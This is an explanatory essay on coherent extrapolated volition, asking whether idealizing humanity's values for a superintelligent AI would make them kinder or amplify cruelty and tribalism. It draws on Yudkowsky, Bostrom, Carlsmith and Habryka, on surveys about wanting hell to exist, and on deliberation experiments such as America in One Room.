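# Would humanity's extrapolated values be benevolent, or could idealization amplify cruelty and tribalism?

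## What is extrapolated volition, and what did its author think could go wrong?

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposed goal for a superintelligent AI, one far better than humans at nearly every kind of thinking. The AI would act on what people would want in common if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), proposed it in 2004. CEV is a form of idealization, which is any procedure that replaces a person's present values with the ones they would hold under better conditions, such as full information or long reflection.

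People disagree about what values extrapolation would produce. Optimists think cruelty and group hatred rest mostly on ignorance and bad reasoning, and would fade as people learned and reflected. Critics suspect that some people would still be cruel without those flaws, and that greater intelligence and knowledge would make them more effective at it. A superintelligence might put the result into effect permanently, so a mistake about human nature could be very hard to undo. Yudkowsky shared some of the critics' worry from the start.

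### Why not give people what they ask for?

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that it is there, but it is in box B. A friend who knows this and hands him box A has done what Fred said but hasn't really helped him, since Fred would have picked box B had he known. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

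Fred's request and his volition differ only slightly when he is choosing between two boxes, but they differ much more when the question is what a superintelligence should do. Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. Fred would need years of education before he could give a useful answer, and by then he might have rejected much of what he now believes. Still, he already has wishes that bear on the question. He doesn't know what a paperclip is, but he wouldn't want anyone to build an AI that turned the solar system into paperclips. The hope is that an AI could model Fred's mind well enough to work out wishes like this one.

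Yudkowsky also has a moral reason for extrapolating people's wishes. People once regarded slavery as normal, and an AI that served their wishes would have kept it going. He wants the AI to look far enough ahead to identify the present-day practices that will later horrify people as slavery does now.

He didn't want humans to treat each other this way, because he thought they are bad at extrapolating one another's volition and too fond of meddling. If Fred has heard the argument for box B and still disagrees, a friend should let it go. Nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests.

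### The definition, clause by clause

Yudkowsky described coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". He called these terms poetic and explained each one.

The diamond example illustrates "knowing more". "Thinking faster" also covers thinking longer and more cleverly. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, see a simpler way and prefer it.

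The clause "more the people we wished we were" matters most for cruelty. People have desires they would rather not have, and Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to follow the wish rather than the desire. For example, Fred may want to kill Steve out of a hatred that Fred wishes he didn't feel. Yudkowsky distinguishes "human", which is what we are, from "humane", which is what we, being human, wish we were. But the wish has to come from the person. If somebody is at peace with their own hatred, this clause gives the AI no basis for discounting that hatred.

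The part about growing up together means that the AI should predict what people would become while influencing each other, not what each would become alone. Yudkowsky had in mind the social forces that make people nicer. Social forces can also make people nastier, and he allowed that the extrapolated people might decide that some of these forces weren't worth following.

The definition also restricts when the AI may act. The AI should act where the extrapolation converges and people's wishes cohere, and leave options open where humanity's future depends on choices people haven't made yet. Coherence depends on how strong and clear wishes are, not only on how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, confused preference of 60%. The extrapolated wishes also apply to the procedure itself, so they could change how the AI extrapolates people's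 volitions or replace the whole system.

Yudkowsky thought coherence would work against group hatred in particular. In his example, Israelis' hatred of Palestinians and Palestinians' hatred of Israelis cancel out, while Gandhi's and Martin Luther King's good wishes for everyone add up. That's a decent reason to expect that mutual hatreds wouldn't dominate the result, but it doesn't protect victims who have no say in the process.

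### Why "no" counts for more than "yes"

Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of how far the AI should trust an extrapolation, and expected to replace them with something more elegant.

- **Spread** is unpredictability. If the AI can only say that Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, Fred's volition about bananas has spread.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. Fred wouldn't want the banana if he got it, and would complain if he didn't.
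- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now. At short distance Fred would readily agree. At medium distance he would need a lot of education and argument, after which it would look obvious. At long distance he would find it incomprehensible.

All three should make the AI more hesitant, but they should weaken a "do this" much faster than a "don't do that". Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's unimaginably distant future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could follow. Yudkowsky says this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes. Ruling out a narrow set of futures takes less consensus than steering into one. The AI should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" If the answers are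 too chaotic to read, it should suspend the work, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

A few pages later Yudkowsky revised his view of these rules. He realised that he had confused an initial process, meant only to find out what humanity wants, with a pleasant society to live in afterwards. Rules that force compromise suit the society, but in the initial process they could be almost impossible to remove, because removing them would itself require a compromise. He now said that the rules might appear at the start if they didn't get in the way, and that a sufficiently strong win might need the power to rewrite the process entirely. He left the contradiction in the paper to show that he was still working things out. The revision made a strong "no" optional, although it is the obvious defence for a minority horrified by what everyone else wants.

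### The 80/20 scenario

Yudkowsky doubted that most people have no wish to be better, but he told readers to treat this hunch as worthless. A fairly small share of humanity could account for all the famous cases of kindness that people like to remember and retell. So he asked what would happen if only 20% of people were nice, or would become nice under extrapolation, and the other 80% were what he called bastards.

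Ordinary selfishness would stop the 80% from voting for a hell with themselves in it, but they might vote to let anyone with computing power do whatever they like with it, including creating and torturing innocent minds. This rule would pass because the only voters it leaves worse off are the 20% who care about fairness, and the victims don't exist yet, so they can't vote. The majority might also rewrite the process to include only themselves, or make sure that the 20% grew selfish too. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility" under CEV as he then understood it.

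This could happen even if most of the 80% aren't sadists, because it only requires them not to care what a few computer owners do to beings outside the electorate. That makes the scenario much harder to dismiss.

He answers people who think humanity is rotten by asking what they are comparing it with. Someone who imagines the torture rule and says "yuck" is applying a standard held in a human brain, and CEV is supposed to work through that part of the person. Similarly, the suggestion that the AI should extrapolate compassion and leave out hatred rests on a human judgment that compassion is better, so the extrapolation should already include that judgment. This is a good reply to someone who thinks that all humans are equally bad, but it is a much weaker reply to the 80/20 case, where the people who say "yuck" exist but are outvoted.

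Yudkowsky refused to guard against this by writing in a bill of rights that no majority could override. He argued that an AI can learn which rights are inalienable only from human minds, so a built-in list would be the programmers' own, imposed on everyone else, which he regarded as taking over the world. His test was to imagine the AI being built by cautious al-Qaeda members who sincerely feared getting it wrong, and to follow whatever advice he would want to give them, which would certainly include not writing in their own convictions. He also expected that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that extrapolated humanity would adopt a bill of rights by itself, but the 80/20 scenario puts that in doubt.

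Yudkowsky would let the programmers refuse to run the AI, but not steer it: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." They could vote to shut it down before it starts, or appoint a Last Judge, a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve it or stop it. If the AI is stopped, they could try another design, such as extrapolating an idealized generic human with a push toward altruism, or an imaginary civilization of unusually nice people. Yudkowsky would allow them "at least three tries", and added that anyone who needs more is incompetent. Choosing one of three outcomes gives the programmers about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3), which he thought tolerable. This is still some steering, and he conceded that people might fairly call it gerrymandering.

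### How much can a Last Judge do?

Yudkowsky thought that a judge who vetoes whatever is horrifying would veto moral progress along with the torture rule. If Americans in 1800 had seen the America of 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Any good future will likewise contain something that horrifies people today. Yudkowsky left open whether a finished theory would call for a judge at all.

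Thomas Cederborg has argued at length that people urgently need to work out which goals are safe to give an AI. Some of his objections in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* are practical. The off switch may fail. Reckless people who are sure of their goal may remove it. Sensible people may disable it if it keeps triggering, because they suspect a fault and a rival team is about to launch something worse.

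Cederborg's more unusual objection concerns a version in which the designers give the veto to an extrapolated person. Suppose they extrapolate a particular man but have made a hidden mistake about what a human mind is. The resulting mind derives from something close to the man, but not from him. It knows that it doesn't derive from a human, so it feels uncomfortable about overruling a project that humans started, and it approves an AI that goes on to hurt the man himself. The man never objects because he never saw the problem, and the AI doesn't object because it has exactly the goal that the designers' definitions gave it. Cederborg argues that there are very many ways to map a person onto an idealized mind, and that no amount of intelligence will reveal the objectively correct one.

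This second argument doesn't apply to the 2004 judge, a living person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, but the practical failures apply to any judge. Cederborg isn't against having a judge, and compares it to a seatbelt, which is useful unless the driver thinks it makes crashes harmless.

### The later version

In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, Yudkowsky restates the proposal with three directions of extrapolation: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more reflectivity, which means greater self-knowledge and to some degree greater self-control. The list no longer includes growing up together. The wish to be a better person remains mainly as self-control, which he admits raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others.

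Yudkowsky is also much more cautious about when to use CEV. He thinks a first AI should do a limited task that gets humanity out of immediate danger, rather than pursue CEV. In a 2023 note, he conceded that Cederborg had found a flaw in one way of bargaining between extrapolated people, and added that unenhanced humans probably shouldn't attempt CEV at all.

The extrapolation base, the set of beings whose values go into the procedure, is every living human, including small children and uncontacted tribes. Yudkowsky's article leaves out animals, the dead and any intelligent aliens. He argues that extrapolated humans will care about animals if it is right to do so, whereas extrapolated animals might have preferences that everyone would regret including. "Everyone alive" is also a simple rule that people can easily agree on. However, the argument about animals relies on extrapolated humans being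 kind to outsiders, and the 80/20 scenario is about humans who aren't.

That scenario returns in the article as the "selfish bastards" problem, with 90% of humanity now happy to own and hurt artificial people. This time Yudkowsky offers a procedure:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone, then extrapolates the people who contributed to the project and gives them a single yes-or-no vote on the result.
2. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out those parts of people that would ignore others' wishes and welfare if they had unchecked power.
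3. The contributors vote again, and after a second rejection the AI shuts down.

He defends the filter by arguing that anyone who thinks it fine to act without regard for others can hardly complain when others do it to them. The filter is a marked change from 2004, when he warned that tampering with CEV to make it come out "right" would defeat its purpose. It also puts a lot of trust in the contributors. Because they vote as extrapolated minds, Cederborg's argument about the wrong mind holding the veto applies in full.

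### Bostrom's case for CEV and his two alternatives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave CEV its best-known defence in chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014). No ethical theory has majority support among philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong, and earlier ages held moral beliefs that now look appalling. People in medieval Europe watched prisoners being tortured to death as respectable entertainment. Giving an AI fixed values based on today's moral beliefs would risk making our errors permanent. Bostrom prefers to let the AI help choose its values, and CEV is his main example of this approach.

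He also thinks CEV could reduce conflict. A member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist could both accept it, because each believes that better informed and less prejudiced people would come to share his or her view. That only works while nobody knows the outcome, which complicates the case for a Last Judge, who would see it in advance. On balance, Bostrom still favours a preview, with a simple veto that the reviewer can use only a few times.

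Yudkowsky warns that if the AI acts only on broad agreement, an "ungenerous blocking vote" could stop it from protecting animals or digital minds. Requiring broad agreement can therefore hurt those whose volitions aren't extrapolated. He doesn't think excluding people with evil preferences is the solution, because those most eager to exclude others may be the worst of them.

One alternative Bostrom considers, which he calls moral rightness, is to tell the AI to do whatever is morally right. Haggstrom (2014), commenting on the book, describes the hope that a superintelligence might succeed at working out what that is. If torturing created minds is wrong, the AI wouldn't allow it, even if 80% of extrapolated humanity wanted it. The proposal makes the large assumption that there are moral truths that don't depend on who is asking, and that the AI can find them. In a 2009 survey that Bostrom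 cites, 56.4% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned toward moral realism, roughly the view that such truths exist, and 27.7% leaned the other way. If there are none, Bostrom suggests that the AI could shut down or fall back on CEV, though falling back on CEV would bring back the risk of a cruel majority.

The moral theory that accompanies CEV makes this worse. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* holds that a person who asks what is right is asking what their own decision-making would favour after extrapolation. "Right" then provides no neutral standard for judging between kind people and cruel ones, and a great deal depends on whose use of the word the AI is interpreting.

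An AI built to do what is morally right could also be terrible for humans, even if it works. If morality requires always producing the greatest possible balance of pleasure over suffering, the AI might convert everything within reach into machinery for generating pleasure, killing everyone. Bostrom would rather reserve one galaxy for people.

His other proposal, moral permissibility, is meant to soften this. The AI would take whichever morally permissible action humanity's CEV prefers. A cruel majority could still shape the future, but only within moral limits, so the AI couldn't adopt the torture rule if torture is impermissible. These limits would leave plenty of room for choice if morality consists of a few basic constraints, but almost none if it always demands the best outcome. This proposal also depends on there being moral truths, and under Bostrom's wording the AI would shut itself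 down if moral realism is false. That would stop the cruel majority from getting its way, but it would also mean that nobody benefits from the AI.

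## Does idealizing a cruel person's values make them kinder?

Whether idealization makes a cruel person kinder depends on why they are cruel. Some people want to hurt others because they believe something false, for example that a neighbour poisoned their well. Others hurt people as a means to an end, like a ruler who jails his rivals to stay in power. And some people want others to suffer for its own sake. Better information should remove a desire that rests on a mistake, and a ruler who no longer has to fear his rivals has much less reason to jail them. It's harder to see why knowledge or security would change somebody who wants suffering for its own sake.

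### Fred and Steve

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to murder Steve, and says it's because Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. An AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he really just hates Steve. But Fred also thinks hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The AI predicts that this wish will grow stronger over the years, even after Fred learns that celestial beings are a myth. When it models a Fred with less hatred, that Fred is horrified by what he had planned. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve isn't part of Fred's volition.

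Correcting Fred's beliefs about Steve wouldn't have been enough to save Steve. If Fred learned that Steve was harmless, he would still hate him and might well find another excuse. Fred's wish to be free of hatred saves Steve. Yudkowsky compares Fred's predictable regret to his disappointment at opening the box without the diamond.

Now suppose Fred knows that Steve is harmless, hates him anyway, and thinks this hatred is one of the best things about himself. Knowing more wouldn't make Fred kinder, because he isn't wrong about anything relevant, and thinking faster would help him plan the murder. If he wishes he were more ruthless, becoming more like the person he wishes he were might make him worse. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to check which of Fred's desires he wants to count before working out what he wants overall, but this Fred wants his hatred to count.

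| Why Fred wants to kill Steve | What would remove the desire |
|---|---|
| He wrongly believes that Steve killed his brother | Knowing more |
| Steve is a rival who threatens his position | A safer way to keep the position, or no longer needing it |
| He hates Steve and wishes he didn't | Becoming more the person he wishes he were |
| He hates Steve and is glad of it | Nothing reliable, though growing up among kinder people might |

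Information alone may not help when Steve is a rival, since a better-informed Fred might be better at getting rid of Steve. Fred's situation has to change too. If Fred is glad that he hates Steve, Steve's main protection is that other people, and Steve himself, don't want Steve dead. That could protect him well if the AI extrapolates everyone's values, but not if it extrapolates only Fred's.

### Ideal advisors and the coherent Caligula

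Philosophers debated idealized desires long before anyone proposed giving them to an AI. According to ideal advisor theory, what is good for you is what a fully informed, rational version of you would want for you. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, lists Richard Brandt and Peter Railton among the many philosophers who have developed or endorsed such views. In one of his examples, eating pineapple would be good for someone who has no desire to eat it but would love it if they tried it.

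This is a theory of what benefits a person, not of what anyone ought to do. If a fully informed sadist still wants to watch people suffer, the theory may imply that watching would be good for him, but not that anybody should let him. CEV uses idealized wishes to decide what happens to everyone, so such a sadist is a much bigger problem for CEV than for a theory of well-being.

In earlier work, Sobel and the philosopher Connie Rosati objected that no single vantage point lets a person fairly compare all the lives they could lead. To choose between life as a nun and life as a gangster, your advisor has to know what each is like from the inside, but living one first would change how the other felt. Similarly, a tyrant who first experienced life as one of his victims might be sickened by his own rule, but if he had decades of absolute power first, he might find the victims contemptible. Philosophers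 call this path dependence, meaning that the outcome of reflection depends on the order in which a person encounters facts, arguments and experiences.

In the 2009 paper, Sobel defends idealizing against a different challenge, from David Enoch. Enoch points out that we clean a watch or change its battery because there is a correct time for it to match. If the watch's reading determined what time it was, there would be no reason to improve the watch. Likewise, if a person's desires make things good for them, there seems to be no reason to idealize those desires. Sobel answers that idealizing gives people an accurate idea of what they are choosing between. Someone running an ice cream tasting would have people cleanse their palates between flavours so that they taste each one properly, without any view about which flavour should win.

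That seems to me a good answer to Enoch, but it also means that idealization may not make people kind. A fair tasting reveals what people like, and some people might turn out to like cruelty. If the designers then added a step to remove cruel desires because they are cruel, they would be rigging the procedure to get the answer they wanted, which is what Enoch suspected idealizers of doing.

Allan Gibbard imagines an "ideally coherent Caligula" who wants other people to suffer and whose beliefs and desires contain no inconsistency for reflection to fix. Sharon Street, who thinks that what matters to a person depends on that person's own attitudes, accepts that he is possible. I think she's right, but we can't infer from this how many people are like him.

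In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith examines the view that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, an idealized version of that person would value it. He similarly concedes that some perfectly coherent agents would maximize suffering without making any mistake by their own standards, but he is more interested in three theoretical problems.

The worst of these for CEV is indeterminacy. Humans have a tangle of beliefs, habits and feelings rather than a fixed list of goals that an AI could read off and preserve while making them smarter. Different ways of sorting out that tangle give different results. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. Her idealized self would value only herself if she had read the book, but would still care about others if she hadn't.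 The altruist would call this change brainwashing today, but after reading the book she would say it had helped her see more clearly.

Letting her idealized self decide whether the book counts would be circular, because who that self is depends on which books she reads. Carlsmith also worries that a person who treats her values as something for a hypothetical self to reveal may neglect her own part in creating them. He thinks people have to choose how much authority to give their hypothetical selves, and a cruel person can make that choice too.

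### How far do human hearts differ?

In a later essay, *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks how much people would still disagree after reflecting. Many people who worry about AI expect an AI whose values differ slightly from ours to produce a worthless future, because powerful optimization magnifies small differences. Carlsmith asks why the same argument wouldn't apply to differences between humans. For example, classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians care mainly about preventing suffering. They agree about most everyday choices, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

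Optimists can reply that most people would converge if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". False beliefs about the world lead to failed predictions, which give people a reason to change their minds, but nothing similar happens to someone whose values are consistent but horrible.

Still, people can disagree a great deal without being cruel. Bob and Sally may each want what's best for themselves without wanting the other to suffer. Carlsmith thinks that very many humans would create a far better future than an AI that only wanted paperclips.

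### Two ways reflection could make people worse

Even a kind person might reflect their way to something terrible. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, illustrates this with a series of future selves, each of whom Armstrong imagines changing his own values a little:

1. The present Armstrong wants to be more altruistic and to value other humans more.
2. His successor becomes perfectly altruistic towards humans and starts to care more about animals.
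3. The third Armstrong sees no good reason to favour humans, so he cares equally about all sentient creatures.
4. The fourth finds sentience hard to define and extends his concern to everything alive.
5. The fifth finds the boundary of life just as blurry, and decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
6. The sixth decides that there is beauty in everything, so he values everything.
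7. The seventh is distressed that animals eat each other and destroy valuable rocks. He decides to destroy all life and preserve the remaining objects in stasis.

Each version of Armstrong approves the next change, but the first would be appalled by the last. Armstrong doesn't claim this is likely, but he argues that wanting to be a better person doesn't guarantee that you will still want the right things several steps later. He would therefore want his present values to take priority if they conflicted greatly with his later ones.

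Some commenters thought that a smarter Armstrong would spot the bad reasoning. For example, "value everything worthwhile" is circular, and a blurry boundary between living and non-living things doesn't make a rock as important as a dog. This is a fair criticism of the example, but it doesn't rule out a subtler version with better arguments. Another suggestion was to let the first Armstrong hear the seventh's case and reject it. That would protect kind people from becoming awful, but a commenter pointed out that it would also let a committed racist reject every future self who had stopped being racist.

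Wei Dai, who has written about these problems for many years, doubts that most people reflect like this. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai writes that the vast majority don't care about working out what is right through careful philosophical reasoning, and are playing status games instead. In a status game, people express the moral views that win them respect from their group. This can do a lot of good if the group admires generosity, but if it admires harshness towards heretics, members can gain respect by outdoing each other in harshness.

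Extrapolation could take this competition much further. The person someone wishes they were may be the person their group admires most, and predicting how people would grow up together could mean predicting a longer contest. But if people only pretend to hate heretics in order to fit in, an AI that can read their minds might find that they don't want to hurt anybody. A lot depends on whether people come to want what they at first only pretended to want, and it seems likely that some do.

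### Would Vladimir Putin's values turn out well?

*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (Habryka, 2026) argues that Putin would probably create a good future if he had everything he wanted, had no need to defend his power, and could make himself wiser. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was comparing this future with an empty universe or one run by an AI with inhuman values. He wasn't claiming that all minds become good as they get smarter. Strictly speaking, he was discussing one man's extrapolated volition, since the "coherent" in CEV (coherent extrapolated volition) mainly refers to combining many people's.

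Habryka mainly argues that much of the cruelty of rulers is instrumental. A dictator has to buy off cronies and crush rivals or somebody else will replace him. Putin probably enjoys admiration, but he probably doesn't enjoy faking elections or disposing of disloyal generals, and he wouldn't need to do either if he had a superintelligence on his side. Habryka also thinks that people exaggerate how evil their enemies are, and that those who reach the top are selected mostly for competence.

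Habryka argues that a ruler who truly hates Bob might torture him forever, which would be terrible, but would need a much stranger motive to create trillions of copies of Bob and torture them too. Habryka also doesn't expect much suffering as a by-product of other goals. For example, the most efficient way to produce beef is probably a factory that grows muscle and fat, with no cow to suffer.

Several commenters on the post thought he had underestimated cruelty for its own sake. Thane Ruthenis argued that many people enjoy terrorizing others, and that a world built for them might contain groups of people who exist to be victims. A factory without a cow wouldn't satisfy somebody who wants the cow to suffer. Another commenter described a hatred of someone, Bob, that no amount of suffering satisfies, so that once Bob's pain is at its maximum, the only thing left is to make more Bobs. Habryka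 replied that this sounded like a dysfunctional loop that most people wouldn't endorse on reflection. The commenter answered that someone with this hatred might see that reflection could free Bob, and so arrange to reflect only in ways that kept Bob in pain.

Habryka guessed that he could be at least 90% confident that Putin's taste for domination wouldn't spoil the outcome, and that there was about a 3% chance that Putin actively wants people tortured. Someone replying in May 2026 guessed that between 5% and 50% of all people value the suffering of others for its own sake, and that such people are overrepresented among the powerful. These numbers are all guesses, and they differ so widely that it's clear nobody in the dispute had much evidence.

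Habryka argues convincingly that we can't infer directly from a ruler's record what he would do with unlimited security. The argument is less convincing about what he would still value once he no longer needed to be cruel. Some cruel habits may start as a means to power and become part of what a person values. A ruler might also remain as indifferent to victims as the majority in Yudkowsky's 80/20 scenario.

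### People who don't want to reflect

Several people in the dispute also doubted that a ruler like Putin would reflect on his values at all. He could ask his AI for longer life and better weapons without ever considering whether he was wrong. Habryka found it hard to believe that an intelligent man would go thousands of years without becoming wiser, but a person can learn a lot about the world while taking care not to change what they want.

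Whether idealization makes someone kinder can depend on whether he learns the truth before he gains the power to edit his own mind. Suppose that Fred hates Steve because he wrongly thinks Steve killed his brother. If Fred learns the truth first, his hatred may fade. If he can edit his mind first, he may decide that forgiving Steve would betray his brother, and make his hatred permanent, so that learning the truth later makes no difference. An AI following Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal should detect that Fred could turn out either way and be more hesitant to act on his behalf. This safeguard is absent when a ruler uses an AI for his own purposes.

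People with strongly sadistic or psychopathic traits may make the same choice without any false belief. Some want to lose these traits, and idealization could help them as it helps the version of Fred who wishes he didn't hate. Others see empathy as a weakness and would regard becoming kinder as damage.

Ideological fanaticism can make ordinary people resist in much the same way. It combines absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil, and a willingness to use any means. A fanatic may think doubt is a sin, so he endorses his refusal to reconsider along with the rest of his creed. Habryka expects most such creeds to collapse when people learn the facts. Someone who wants unbelievers to burn only because he thinks God demands it should change his mind if he learns that there is no God. Ruthenis worried that the wish for a hell may have become part of the believer's picture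 of a just world. In that case the wish would survive the loss of his faith, and he could use a superintelligence to build the hell himself.

Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI predicts what a religious fanatic would think if he reflected, even if he never does. But Yudkowsky wanted people's volitions extrapolated as they wish, and this fanatic doesn't want his extrapolated to views that conflict with his faith. If the AI respects that wish, his cruelty enters the result unchanged; otherwise, someone else has decided what counts as reflecting well.

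## What do surveys, experiments and history show about reflection and cruelty?

Nobody has observed an idealized human, so all the evidence is indirect. Surveys show how many people hold cruel values now. Experiments show how opinions move after a few hours or days of discussion, and history shows how societies have changed over centuries. All of this involves far less reflection than CEV would, but it gives some idea of where people start and which way they tend to move.

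### How many people want there to be a hell?

Retributivism is the view that it is good in itself for wrongdoers to suffer. Most people are retributivists to some degree, but they usually want limited punishments for a fairly small number of serious offenders. David Althaus and colleagues wanted to know how many people would go much further. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), they describe a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries. They analysed only the 1,084 respondents who passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly, gave a plausible age and didn't badly contradict themselves.

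To count as "consistent and concerning", a person had to give three answers:

1. They agreed that "if hell didn't exist, or if it stopped existing, we should create it", in order "to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". Agreeing meant choosing at least 5 on a 7-point scale.
2. They chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain.
3. They said that at least 1% of all people deserve unbearable pain forever.

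The researchers also repeated the test with two other statements in place of the one about hell.

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if it doesn't exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

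Belief in God can't fully explain these answers, since most people in the UK and China are atheists or agnostics. More than half of the participants thought that at least 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, and a quarter put the figure at 7% or higher, so most had more than a few tyrants in mind.

Althaus and colleagues give several reasons to be cautious about their survey results. They recruited people online, so the samples don't represent whole countries, and the translated questions may have meant slightly different things. Paid respondents often hurry, and may have used a question about hell to express disapproval of evil people. Many also gave inconsistent answers. In Pakistan, 51% agreed with the statement about hell, but only 25% agreed and also chose "forever", and only 10.5% passed all three parts. Just 13% of the Pakistani sample had met the inclusion criteria.

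After publication, a reader noticed a table implying that a quarter of Chinese respondents thought at least 58% of humanity deserved eternal agony. The table included almost all respondents, even careless ones. Among those who met the criteria, a quarter thought at least 10% of humanity deserved it. The reader replied that the large difference suggested the Chinese answers remained less reliable after filtering. The researchers answered that someone choosing at random would rarely pass the three-part test, and that the results held up even without any filters.

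They're right about random answers, which would pass only about 4% of the time (three chances in seven, times one in eleven, times almost one). It's harder to rule out people who agree with whatever they read or pick the last option, because "forever" was the last of 11 options. Such answers could explain some of the difference between countries, but they seem unlikely to explain all of the support for hell, since a stricter sample of 748 people, who had also written thoughtful comments, gave only slightly milder answers.

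Wanting to create hell correlated only weakly with sadism (0.25) and with several measures of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37). So many of the people who want a hell probably don't enjoy cruelty in everyday life, but think that some people deserve to suffer. This is mildly encouraging, because beliefs about what people deserve often depend on beliefs about free will or about what those people did, which more knowledge could change. But some respondents might accept every fact about the causes of human behaviour and still want the hell.

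The survey can't settle this, because it measures unreflective answers. Nobody asked the respondents to imagine a year of the punishment, let alone eternity, or to defend their answer to someone who disagreed. An obvious next step would be to have them discuss the question and count how many change their minds. The results are more worrying if an AI simply does what people ask, because, as Althaus and colleagues point out, using such an AI to carry out a wish might take no more thought than answering a survey.

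### What happens when people talk it over

Some political scientists have tried to measure what people think after reflection. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues use "full-consideration" attitudes to mean the attitudes people would hold after unlimited reflection on unlimited information. This is very close to what an AI would have to predict under CEV. Experiments can take people only a small part of the way toward such attitudes, but they show that the conditions of discussion matter a great deal.

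*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, America in One Room. In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States completed a long weekend of discussion in Dallas. They met in mixed groups of about 13, with moderators trained to hide their views. Participants received briefing materials with the best arguments for and against each proposal, which experts from opposing sides had checked, and could question panels of experts. They didn't have to vote in front of the others or reach a group decision. They rated 47 proposals privately before and after the weekend, and a control group of 844 people who did not attend answered the same questions.

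Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals on which they had started far apart. They also felt warmer towards each other. On a scale of warmth, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' average rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group hardly changed. People who had taken the most extreme positions generally warmed the most.

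Immigration is the most relevant topic here, because it concerns people outside the electorate. Before the weekend, 79% of Republicans wanted to make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the US legally. Afterwards, 40% did. All participants were registered voters, so no undocumented immigrants took part, though many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances. The shift is some evidence against Yudkowsky's fear that a majority would ignore the interests of anyone without a vote.

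However, many of the Republicans had thought that immigrants paid no taxes and might cause crime. Colorado Politics (2026) reports that the discussions corrected these beliefs. So the weekend may mostly have fixed factual mistakes, which is the easy case for idealization. It also didn't make people more generous on every issue. Democrats' support fell from 82% to 59% for a $15 minimum wage and from 62% to 21% for giving every newborn a government-funded bond, partly because they worried about the cost.

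The changes of opinion didn't last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin and other colleagues scored participants' views from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The average on immigration fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but had risen back to 4.01 ten months later. Across all five topics, the remaining change was no longer clearly different from the control group's. The weekend did have a lasting effect on how people voted.

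This makes it harder to infer people's considered values. The same voters held different views after four days of balanced discussion than after months of an ugly election campaign. An AI that predicted their views under permanently good conditions might arrive at the first set of views, while one that predicted how those views would actually develop might arrive at something closer to the second.

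The organizers have repeated the exercise several times. *America in One Room*, a follow-up document from Helena, which co-created the event, lists three national experiments in which discussion brought the parties closer. In June 2025, the organizers held a smaller version with 175 voters in Philadelphia. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that dissatisfaction with American democracy fell from 75% to 54% afterward. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides, Reduce Polarization* reports that Republican support for more low-skilled work visas rose from 9% to 30%. These figures compare the same people before and after, without a control group, so they are weaker evidence than the 2019 results. The same team ran all of these events.

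### The same discussion among people who agree

Talking can also push people further apart. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together 63 people in Colorado in 2005. Groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and separate groups from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three and the conservatives became more conservative. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010) reports that views within the groups also became more alike, and that even people's anonymous opinions became more extreme.

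Fishkin and colleagues summarize two explanations Sunstein gives for this. A group that leans one way will mostly hear arguments for that side, so even someone who weighs them fairly will move further in the same direction. People also compare themselves with those around them and adjust their views to fit in. Sunstein (2009) thinks that extreme movements often begin in isolated groups of like-minded people, and that these groups can move ordinary people to violence.

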